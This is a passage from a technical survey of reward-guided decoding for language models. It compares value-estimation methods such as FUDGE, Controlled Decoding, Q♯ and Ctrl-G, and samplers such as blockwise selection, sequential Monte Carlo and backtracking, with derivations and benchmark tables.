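Choosing the risky token makes sense despite its lower average reward, because that average of 0.4 assumes the base model writes the ending, and the sampler will tilt the ending too. At $\beta=0.2$, tilting raises the chance of a good ending after the risky token from 0.40 to 0.99. The average reward becomes 0.990, and the penalty for diverging from the base model is 0.171. The difference is 0.819, which equals $V(\text{risky})$.

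The expected-reward rule tilts the ending in the same way, because the average reward of a finished text is just its reward. It therefore chooses the first token as if the base model would write the rest, but then tilts the rest too. Its texts have an average reward of 0.685, compared with 0.907 under the exact rule, and its KL-regularised objective is 0.614 instead of 0.717. The expected-reward rule would be correct if a developer could change only the first token and had to leave the rest to the base model.

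*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two rules can choose opposite branches. In its example, the left branch always earns 0.1, and the right branch earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. As $\beta$ shrinks, the expected-reward rule settles on the left branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule settles on the right branch and earns 1. The paper adds that the exact rule also diverges less from the base model if the base model takes the left branch much less often than the right. However, the proof counts only the divergence at the first choice. The exact rule must then also pick an ending that has probability 0.05, which adds $\log 20\approx3.0$ to its divergence, so over whole texts it diverges less only if the base model takes the left branch less than a twentieth as often as the right.

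With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two rules always rank tokens in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they favor the better one. If $p$ is the chance of success, then $W=1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The expected-reward rule favors the better token too weakly when success is rare. At $\beta=0.1$, a token that raises $p$ from 1% to 2% doubles $W$, but the expected-reward rule multiplies the token's weight by only $e^{0.1}=1.11$. When success is common, the rule favors the better token much too strongly. A token that raises $p$ from 50% to 100% also doubles $W$, but the expected-reward rule multiplies its weight by $e^{5}=148$.

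### Reward models applied to prefixes

The easiest option is to apply an ordinary reward model to each prefix as if it were complete, without training anything new. ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) uses the reward model to score the prefix extended by each candidate token, then adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such scores can be meaningless. Developers usually fit a reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

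$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w)-r(x_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $x_w$ is the response that annotators preferred and $x_l$ is the other one. The loss contains only the scores of complete responses. A network could assign any number to an unfinished text without changing the loss, so the training data do not determine those numbers. In an extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every prefix scores zero until the last token. A sampler using these scores would write exactly like the base model up to that point.

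Even sensible scores for partial texts might measure the wrong thing. Half of a correct proof is a poor proof but a promising prefix.

In practice, the scores do carry some information. Rashid and colleagues had GPT2-large, a small language model, summarise Reddit posts, and a separate reward model graded the summaries. The average grade was −0.11 without guidance and 1.57 with ARGS. The network that scores unfinished texts apparently applies some of what it learned about whole texts to them. On English–German translation, though, ARGS lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, a change smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 3.5 points.

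Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes as well as on complete responses. They cut both responses in a preference pair at the same length, assume that the preferred response also has the preferred beginning, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss at many lengths. This raised the average grade for summaries to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller on general dialogue and instruction following, where drawing ten complete responses and keeping the best did far better but took more computation.

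Their prefix-trained model estimates neither $V$ nor $\bar r$. They argue that, with unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores should give the probability that a response continuing one is preferred to a response continuing the other. In general, no single score per prefix can do this. Suppose one prefix's endings always have reward 0, and another's have reward +10 or −10 with equal chance. Each wins half the comparisons between them, so they need equal scores. But against a prefix whose endings always have reward 2, the first wins about 12% of the time and the second about 50%. Separately, Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler follows a ratio of two tilted distributions, defined over prefixes of different lengths, rather than the tilted distribution for any single reward over whole texts. They accept this in exchange for a fast procedure.

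### Classifying prefixes by how the text ended

Giving each prefix the label of its finished text is an older idea, and for yes/no properties it leads to the exact target. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use it to train a future discriminator. They check whether a finished text has the property, cut the text at every position, and give all the resulting prefixes the same label $b$, which is 1 or 0. A 20-token text yields 20 training examples. The classifier returns a number $\psi(s)$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy

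$$-b\log\psi(s)-(1-b)\log\big(1-\psi(s)\big).$$

If 30 of every 100 texts that begin with $s$ end up with the property, the average loss is smallest at $\psi(s)=0.3$. So the classifier learns the chance of success, even though every training label is 0 or 1.

During generation, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies each one's base probability by the classifier's output for the extended prefix, and rescales. It needs the base model's output probabilities but not its weights. The classifier can be much smaller than the base model.

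The learned probability depends on where the endings come from. If the training texts were written by people, the classifier learns how often those people's texts have the property after a given beginning. Exact conditioning requires that frequency for the base model's texts, so the endings should be sampled from the base model, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The labels are also very noisy. Long prefixes almost never recur, so the training data contains only one outcome for each, and the network has to pool outcomes from similar prefixes. If the property is rare, nearly all the outcomes are failures.

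Yang and Klein tested the method on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of a couplet, the program had to write a second line that kept to iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A rule-based checker marked each line as pass or fail. The rhyme and the sentence ending are settled only at the tenth syllable, but the earlier words limit what can fit there.

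Yang and Klein used GPT2-Medium as the base model and sampled 10 million texts from it. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on these texts. The rhyme and sentence-ending predictors also received the number of syllables remaining, and the rhyme predictor received the required sound. During generation, the program added the three predictors' outputs to the base model's log-probabilities. This is correct only if the three properties are independent given the prefix, which Yang and Klein assumed.

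| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned base model | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

The fine-tuned model was trained on similar texts, each with the desired properties stated at the start. PPLM, an earlier method, changes the base model's internal activations during generation to make a property more likely. Grammaticality is the average probability, according to a classifier, that the text is grammatical, and perplexity measures how improbable the line is under another language model.

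FUDGE's success rate of 0.44 means about 68 correct couplets out of 154, compared with about 32 for fine-tuning. Its predictors could not have learned from complete examples, because the training texts contained essentially no correct couplets. Shakespeare's own lines fail the checker more than half the time because its rules are narrow, and Yang and Klein advise against taking the near-tie between him and FUDGE seriously. FUDGE's higher perplexity may partly reflect the task, since lines that satisfy all three constraints are unusual under the base model.

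Exact conditioning would pass the checker every time, so the gap between 0.44 and 1 also measures the effect of the approximations, which include the learned estimates, the independence assumption and the restriction to the ten most likely tokens when sampling. The test did not check whether the successful lines appeared in the right proportions. Yang and Klein note that a program that enforces metre and rhyme word by word could score 100%. Such a program would need rules that it can check before the text is finished, and their other two tasks, formality and topic, have no such rules. They describe FUDGE as planning when it chooses early words that allow for later ones.

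### Regression and bootstrapping

Controlled Decoding extends the FUDGE procedure to graded rewards. In the variant called CD-FUDGE, the base model completes each training prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a network $v_\theta$ learns to predict that score from every prefix of the response. The loss is

$$\frac12\sum_t\big(v_\theta(s_t)-r(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix after $t$ tokens. The average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label, which here is $\bar r(s_t)$. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss one would use if the true averages were available. The result does not guarantee the best such point.

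The same regression would learn $W$ if the labels were $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. But at $\beta=0.1$ a reward of 1 becomes a label of 22,026 and a reward of 0 becomes a label of 1, so a few successes would dominate the squared error.

As with FUDGE, each label is a single outcome. A prefix with a 40% chance of success gets a label of 0 or 1, and never 0.4. The second variant, CD-Q, reduces this noise by using the network's own estimates one token later as the label. For an unfinished text, the label is

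$$\sum_a p_0(a\mid s_t)\,v_\theta(s_ta),$$

and for a finished text it is the reward. Each update treats the label as a constant and moves $v_\theta(s_t)$ towards it. This technique, called bootstrapping, works because $\bar r$ obeys the same recursion as $W$. The label takes every possible next token into account, instead of following the one continuation that happened to occur. The training texts also need not come from the base model, because its next-token probabilities enter through the formula.

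In exchange, CD-Q has to run the base model throughout training and score every possible next token. The labels are also only as accurate as the network. At first only the estimates for finished texts rest on real rewards, and repeated updates have to carry that information back towards the prompt, along with any errors. Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping for this reason, calling it "notoriously unstable" in deep networks. The soft Bellman equation gives a version of this method for the exact target. Zhao and colleagues describe its loss as the squared difference between $\log\psi(s)$ and $\log\sum_a p_0(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)$, where $\psi$ is the estimate of $W$.

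Mudgal and colleagues tested both variants with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and the starting point for the prefix scorer. They varied the strength of the guidance and plotted reward against divergence from the base model. When the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, choosing token by token with either scorer gave more reward at the same divergence than fine-tuning with DPO or IPO, which learn directly from preferences.

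The results were weaker when the reward came from human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-by-token guidance improved little on the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise selection, which uses the scorer to choose among several short continuations, did much better but fell short of best-of-$K$, which writes $K$ complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On summaries, blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but again did not match best-of-$K$. On length, it matched best-of-$K$ with 6 candidates instead of 50.

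Part of the weakness on human judgements probably comes from the scorers. Mudgal and colleagues used the scorers to predict which of two finished responses people had preferred. On held-out pairs, both scorers were right about 63% of the time and the reward model about 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The scorers therefore failed to reproduce part of the reward model's scoring even in the easiest case, when the response was complete and they had no remaining text to account for. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noise in the data and regard the test as a necessary but not sufficient check.

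With blockwise selection, the CD-Q scorer still performed about as well as best-of-$K$ when it was paired with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. This is somewhat surprising, because the true value of a prefix depends on which base model continues it. But blockwise selection uses only the ranking of the candidates, which may transfer between models more easily than exact values do.

### Contrastive twist learning

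Zhao and colleagues start from the distribution over prefixes that an estimate implies. If $\psi_t$ is the current estimate of $W$ for prefixes of length $t$, up to a constant, then the implied distribution is

$$\pi_t(s)=\frac{p_0(s)\,\psi_t(s)}{Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Their method, contrastive twist learning, minimises the total divergence between the correct prefix distributions and these:

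$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_t(s_t)\big).$$

The name comes from the form of the updates. To reduce the loss, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^*}\big[\nabla\log\psi_t(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\psi_t(s)\big].$$

The method raises the estimate on prefixes of texts drawn from the tilted distribution and lowers it on prefixes drawn from the distribution that the current estimate implies. In the example with tokens A and B, B begins 51% of the texts in the tilted distribution. If training starts from equal estimates, B initially begins 20% of the texts in the implied distribution, so the updates raise $\psi(B)$ relative to $\psi(A)$. The increases and decreases balance when B begins 51% of the texts in both distributions, which happens when $\psi(B)/\psi(A)=4.12$, the true ratio of values. Neither the method nor exact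 sampling requires the absolute size of $W$.

Samples from the tilted distribution are hard to get because producing them is the goal of the whole procedure. If success is common enough, rejection sampling provides them. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues draw a batch of texts using the current estimates and weight each text by its true score, so poor early estimates produce poor training data. They also use weighted samples to approximate the second expectation.

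Ordinary sampling provides exact samples for one task, infilling, in which the model has to write a passage that leads into a given continuation. Zhao and colleagues have the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last 10 as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the base model conditioned on that continuation.

They compared several ways of learning the estimate, using GPT2-Medium and a small model trained on children's stories. SIXO trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target texts from prefixes of base-model texts. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds give $W(s)/Z$. The methods in the last two rows of the table train a new sampler without a separate value estimate. Each cell gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, the divergence of the resulting texts from the target, and then the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$, which is large when the sampler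 misses part of the target. Lower is better.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG (direct) | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
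| PPO (direct) | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

This test measures the distance from the sampler's target distribution, which most tests of guided generation do not. FUDGE came last among the four value-learning methods in five of the six comparisons, and its labels are probably least informative when success is very rare, as with toxic stories or a specific ten-token continuation. Of the four, contrastive learning was best on stories and reviews, and SIXO was best on infilling. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ in training and had the lowest value on that measure for toxic stories. DPG minimises the reverse divergence and did best when exact samples were available.

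### Predicting the whole distribution of rewards

The distribution of final rewards when the base model completes a prefix is enough to compute all three targets. In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues train a scorer to predict this distribution, and the sampler averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over it to get $W$. In the safe/risky example, the scorer would learn that the safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while the risky token leads to 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to 0. A scorer for the average reward would learn only the averages, 0.5 and 0.4.

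For right-or-wrong answers, the scorer outputs a probability of success and training minimises the binary cross-entropy, as in FUDGE. For other rewards, the scorer assigns a probability to each of several bins covering the possible range, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the bin containing the actual reward. The learned distribution does not depend on $\beta$, so a developer can change $\beta$ during generation without retraining.

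Zhou and colleagues also collect data differently. A guided sampler reaches prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so a scorer trained only on the base model's texts gets few examples of them. Q♯ therefore has the current guided sampler write up to a randomly chosen point and the base model finish the text, as the definition of $W$ requires. It adds these texts to the training set, retrains the scorer and repeats. The value to be estimated stays the same throughout, whereas in standard reinforcement learning it changes whenever the sampler does.

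At low temperatures, small errors in the estimated probability of a rare success can still matter a great deal. If a prefix has no chance of success but the scorer gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance, then at $\beta=0.1$ its estimated $W$ is 23 instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the scorer can represent the true distributions, and one term in its error bound grows exponentially with the gap between the highest possible reward and the soft value, divided by $\beta$.

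The tests of Q♯ used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). A one-billion-parameter scorer guided eight-billion-parameter Llama models at $\beta=0.1$. The comparison method, labelled CD, uses the average reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, followed by the divergence from the base model.

| Base model and test | Unguided | CD | Q♯ | Divergence, CD | Divergence, Q♯ |
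|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

The gains in accuracy over CD are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, and the change of target may not explain all of them. Zhou and colleagues describe CD as also using squared error and a fixed dataset. In their separate tests, replacing squared error with the distributional loss added 0.9 to 2 points, and a second round of data collection added about 1. The difference in divergence is much larger and in the direction the algebra predicts. Once a solution is likely to succeed, the expected-reward rule still responds strongly to small differences in the chance of success, while the exact rule does not.

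The scorer can be far smaller than the model it guides. With the same one-billion-parameter scorer, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 63.1% of MATH problems instead of 60.6%, and a three-billion-parameter scorer raised this to 64.1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by only about one point, and its majority votes over eight answers became very slightly less accurate.

Another experiment isolates the benefit of sending information back to an early token. In a star graph, several paths lead out from a centre, and the model has to write the path to a given goal. The first step determines whether the answer is right, because the model then only has to follow the chosen path. Ordinary next-token training produces a model that picks the first step at random, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE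 and the preference method RPO did not improve on this, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Guidance by either Q♯ or expected reward raised accuracy to nearly 100%. This fits the analysis of right-or-wrong rewards, where the two targets rank the candidate tokens in the same order.

### Exact values from a simpler model

A scorer needs no labelled examples when the constraint can be written as rules. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ctrl-G, which computes the value using a simpler model in place of the base model. Ctrl-G samples texts from the base model and fits a hidden Markov model to them. In a hidden Markov model, the rest of the text depends on the past only through the current hidden state, which is one of a fixed number of states.

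Ctrl-G then expresses the constraint as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads a text token by token and keeps track of what matters. For the rule that the phrase "gets cold" must appear, three states are enough: no part of the phrase has just appeared, "gets" has just appeared, and the phrase is complete. Let $B_t(z,u)$ be the chance of meeting the constraint when, after $t$ tokens, the hidden state is $z$ and the automaton is in state $u$. It obeys

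$$B_t(z,u)=\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z)\sum_a P(a\mid z')\,B_{t+1}\big(z',\delta(u,a)\big),$$

where $\delta(u,a)$ is the automaton's state after reading token $a$. At the maximum length, $B$ is 1 if the automaton has accepted the text and 0 if it has not. This is the backward message of a hidden Markov model, extended to follow the constraint. The computation is feasible because the number of pairs $(z,u)$ at each position is fixed, while the number of prefixes grows exponentially.

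During generation, Ctrl-G averages $B$ over the hidden states that are plausible given the prefix and multiplies the base model's next-token probability by the result. This value is exact for the hidden Markov model and approximate for the language model. The output still always meets the constraint, because any token that would make meeting it impossible gets a value of zero. A new constraint requires a new automaton but no further training, whereas FUDGE would need a new classifier.

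Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on CommonGen, where the model has to write a sentence that uses three to five given words in any inflected form. With GPT2-large, Ctrl-G met the constraint in 100% of cases. They report 47.0% for FUDGE, even though its base model had been trained on the task's keywords. Ctrl-G's sentences were also closer to the reference sentences.

The probabilities matter as well as the guarantee. A filter that only removes tokens incompatible with the constraint can guarantee that a sentence ends with "in the park", but in Zhang and colleagues' example it attaches the phrase to unrelated text. Ctrl-G starts with people walking, so the ending fits. When people judged text inserted into stories under such constraints, a seven-billion-parameter model guided by Ctrl-G produced text that was both fluent and compliant more often than GPT-4 did, by more than 30 percentage points.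 That comparison dates from 2024, but it shows that a hidden Markov model can usefully approximate a language model much larger than GPT-2.

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) lists word counts and the presence of key phrases among the constraints that finite automata can represent. Helpfulness and mathematical correctness have no comparably compact automaton, so estimating the value for them still requires a scorer trained on outcomes.

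## Sampling with an imperfect value estimate

For a real language model, all of these scorers are approximations, and a sampler applies them at every token. An error too small to matter once can change the finished texts considerably when it recurs a thousand times. A sampler can correct for such errors by using more computation during generation. It can choose among several continuations, resample a population of partial texts, or erase some of the text generated so far.

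### What an exact value saves

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a toy problem that shows how much an exact value helps and how easily errors undo that benefit. The vocabulary has three tokens, here called red, blue and black. The base model picks each with probability 1/3, and a text qualifies if it doesn't contain black. A sampler with the exact value never picks black, and picks red and blue equally often because both leave the same chance of finishing without black.

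Rejecting whole texts gives the same distribution, but a text of $H$ tokens is accepted with probability $(2/3)^H$. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about $10^{176}$ drafts per accepted text on average, while rejecting single tokens takes 1.5 tries per token, or 1,500 in all.

In general, the two costs depend on the factors compared earlier, the largest increase in the probability of any text and of any token:

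$$C_{\text{seq}}=\max_x\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)},\qquad C_{\text{act}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{p^*(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}.$$

Rejecting whole texts takes about $C_{\text{seq}}$ tries, while rejecting individual tokens using an exact value function takes about $H\,C_{\text{act}}$. An exact value function can therefore reduce the number of tries from exponential to roughly linear in the length of the text.

### How small errors accumulate

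Suppose that the estimate is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in red, and exact otherwise. The sampler writes red with probability $1.1/2.1=52.4\%$ instead of 50%. Over 1,000 tokens, it writes red about 524 times on average instead of 500. Under correct sampling, the number of reds has a standard deviation of about 16, so the average is about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is about 0.55 here and about 0.98 at 10,000 tokens. The distance grows because the excess of red is proportional to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. To hold the distance steady, the error in the estimate would have to shrink as $1/\sqrt H$. Every text still qualifies, so counting successes would not reveal the problem.

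In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, sampling goes wrong even though the value estimate does not systematically favour one token. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the tilt multiplies a text's probability by $e$ for every 1 it contains. With exact values, the sampler writes 1 with probability $e/(1+e)=73\%$. Suppose the estimate instead gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives both candidates for the next token the same value, so the sampler writes 1 half the time, like the base model. If the reward is the share of 1s and $\beta=1/H$, which produces this tilt, the KL-regularised objective is 0.50 instead of 0.62 for texts of any length.

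To see where errors accumulate, write $\psi$ for the estimate, $s_t$ for the prefix after $t$ tokens, and $\bar\psi(s)=\sum_a p_0(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)$ for the average estimate one token later. The sampler divides by $\bar\psi$ at each step to make the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying its token probabilities along a text gives

$$q(x)=p_0(x)\,\frac{\psi(x)}{\bar\psi(s_0)}\,\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}\frac{\psi(s_t)}{\bar\psi(s_t)}.$$

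When the value is exact, the recursion for $W$ makes every factor in the product equal to 1. In the red and blue example, the factor is $1.1/1.05=1.048$ after each red and $1/1.05=0.952$ after each blue, and these factors multiply along the text.

If the estimate is instead the exact value for some other reward, it satisfies the recursion, the product disappears, and the sampler follows that reward's tilted distribution exactly. For example, a faulty reward might give 10% too much weight to every text that starts with red. Its exact value is then 10% too high at every prefix that starts with red, so its errors are as large and widespread as before. But only the first token has the wrong probability, and the total variation distance is 0.024 at any length. In general, if such an estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value everywhere, no text's probability is wrong by more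 than a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^2$.

A value network trained by regression is not guaranteed to satisfy the recursion. Values defined through a fine-tuned model's probabilities may be harder to learn, but they satisfy it automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier experiments found these implicit values better for token-by-token guidance.

### Choosing among blocks

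The simplest way to handle an imperfect value estimate is to make fewer choices with it. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the base model generates $K$ separate continuations of $M$ tokens each. The prefix scorer scores each extended prefix, and the sampler keeps the highest-scoring one. This repeats until the chosen block ends the text. With blocks of 32 tokens, a 512-token response requires 16 choices instead of 512.

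For the same $K$, this generates about as many tokens as best-of-$K$ on whole responses. But a user can see the first block as soon as the scorer has chosen it, whereas best-of-$K$ must finish every response first. Mudgal and colleagues bound the divergence from the base model for a response of $L$ tokens by

$$\Big(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\Big\lceil\frac LM\Big\rceil.$$

With $K=4$, the bound is 0.64 for one block and 2.5 for four blocks, so shorter blocks allow stronger steering and a larger departure from the base model.

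The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so rescaling them all does no harm. But choosing the highest score can magnify a small error. In the red and blue example, take blocks of one token and $K=8$. The method picks the overrated red whenever it appears among the eight candidates, which happens 96% of the time. A 10% error thus produces texts that are 96% red, compared with 52.4% when the sampler draws tokens in proportion to their estimated values.

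Picking the options with the highest values can fail even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-value partial texts at each step. In a small version of their example, the base model writes 20 random bits. A text that begins with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A text that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value, or average reward, is therefore 1/512 after a first bit of 1 and 1/1024 after a first bit of 0. A beam search that keeps 512 or fewer partial texts discards every text that begins with 0 by the tenth bit, and ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that uses the same values as weights begins with 0 a third of the time, and in those cases it always ends with a reward of 1.

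Blockwise selection is a practical way to get high rewards, but Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that it is not designed to solve the whole-text objective. Drawing more candidates does not bring its output closer to the tilted distribution.

### Resampling a population of partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does approach the tilted distribution as computation increases. Zhao and colleagues apply it to language models as follows. The program maintains $K$ partial texts, called particles. It extends each by one token from a proposal distribution $q$, gives each a weight, and then draws $K$ particles from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Promising texts tend to get copied and unpromising ones to disappear. When a particle with prefix $s$ receives the token $a$, its weight is

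$$w=\frac{p_0(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{\psi(sa)}{\psi(s)}.$$

The first ratio corrects for drawing the token from $q$ instead of the base model. The second measures how much the token changed the estimated value. At the last token, the true $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ replaces $\psi(sa)$. When the weights along a text are multiplied, the estimates cancel and leave only the true reward, so errors at unfinished prefixes affect the method's efficiency but not its target distribution. The method then uses the final weights to select a finished text.

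The base model is the simplest proposal, but it may need many particles. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights at each step vary least if the proposal is the guided rule, $q(a\mid s)\propto p_0(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)$. The weight is then $\bar\psi(s)/\psi(s)$, the inverse of the mismatch that accumulates in token-by-token sampling. In the red and blue example, it is 0.955 if the prefix ends in red and 1.05 if it ends in blue, so resampling removes the excess red one step after it is sampled. With resampling, an estimate that lags by one token also becomes useful. It cannot help choose the next token, but one step later it gives particles that ended in 1 a weight $e$ times that of particles that ended in 0.

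With a finite population these corrections are only approximate. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove how many particles are enough when the base model is the proposal. Their bound uses $C_{\text{act}}$ and the $\chi^2$-divergence, an average of squared relative differences, between the correct distribution over prefixes of each length and the one that the estimate implies. If this divergence never exceeds $D$, then with $N$ particles

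$$\text{total variation distance}\;\le\;H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}\,(1+D)}{N}}.$$

The bound explains why resampling tolerates errors that ruin token-by-token sampling. In the red and blue example, the distribution implied at any length is $p_0(s)\,\psi(s)$, rescaled, and it is wrong only about the last token. $D$ is therefore about 0.002 whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand, and the 10% error adds almost nothing to the number of particles required. Even so, the formula requires 150 million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1 at 1,000 tokens. This number is only sufficient, so far fewer may be enough in practice.

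*Reject, Resample, Repeat* also proves that this form of SMC needs on the order of $\sqrt H$ particles even with a perfect value estimate, although the exact token rule needs only one text. With a perfect estimate, a modified version needs only one particle. It picks a prefix at random from the current set, adds a token from the base model, and keeps the result with probability proportional to $\psi(sa)/\psi(s)$, repeating until the new set is full. If the estimate is only within a constant factor of the truth, every method that does not explore continuations before choosing needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as $\log H/\log\log H$. There is still a gap between this lower bound and the number known to be sufficient.

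Fewer particles are enough under a different assumption about the errors. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) assumes that the estimate at each prefix is within a fixed factor of the average estimate for the finished texts that the base model would produce from it. A number of particles proportional to the length of the text then suffices, with the other constants held fixed. This condition is stronger than agreement between the estimates at neighbouring prefixes, because small discrepancies between neighbours could multiply along the text.

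Hwang and colleagues tested the approach on agents in three simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). They ran 15 attempts in parallel and resampled them at a few chosen steps according to a learned value. For comparison, they also ran 15 attempts independently. They reported the highest-reward attempt from each method. In the table, each agent uses the same prompting method throughout, and higher scores are better.

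| Environment and model | Best of 15 | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Resampling improved results in five of these six cases and made them noticeably worse in the sixth. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was so good at TextCraft that its attempts gave the value network little variety to learn from, and that resampling then discarded some good attempts. The quality of the value estimates matters elsewhere too. When they prompted an untrained language model for the estimates, resampling did not consistently beat independent attempts.

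These experiments measure the best reward found, so they do not show whether the attempts follow the tilted distribution. This target is also slightly unusual because it treats the environment's responses as part of the base distribution. If those responses are random, resampling favours lucky attempts as well as good decisions.

### Backtracking

A sampler that can erase tokens can use an estimate that arrives too late. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, which treats generation as a random walk on a tree. Each prefix is a point in the tree. Adding a token moves one step away from the prompt, and erasing the last token moves one step back. At the prefix $s$, the options have the following weights:

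- add the token $a$: $p_0(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)$
- erase the last token: $\psi(s)$

The walk stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks an option in proportion to its weight. It cannot erase the prompt, and once the text is finished, the only option is to erase the last token. Apart from staying put, which is a technical device to make the walk converge, the only change from ordinary guided sampling is the option to erase.

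In the long run, the walk visits finished texts in the correct proportions, even when the estimates at unfinished ones are wrong. Suppose the walk visits each prefix $s$ in proportion to $p_0(s)$ times the total weight of its options. The flow from $s$ to $sa$ is then proportional to $p_0(s)\,p_0(a\mid s)\,\psi(sa)=p_0(sa)\,\psi(sa)$. The flow back from $sa$ to $s$ is the same, so these proportions do not change. At a finished text, the only option is to erase, and that option has the true weight $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The walk therefore visits finished texts in proportion to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is the tilted distribution. Errors at unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk spends there and how quickly it converges.

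With the lagging estimate, the walk adds 0s and 1s equally often, but when it moves, it erases a final 0 with probability 65% and a final 1 with probability 41%. The preference for 1s therefore comes from backtracking, because the estimate lags too much to affect which token is added.

The walk takes many more steps than ordinary generation. If the estimate is exact, erasing has the same weight as all the ways of continuing put together, so the walk is as likely to go backward as forward. Such a walk takes on the order of $H^2$ steps to cover a distance of $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and the final reward is exact, then about

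$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

steps bring the distribution of finished texts within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, however, and the program must then run it again. This raises the total to order $H^3$, which a modification that makes the walk linger at finished texts reduces to $H^2$. For 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with a thousand for ordinary generation.

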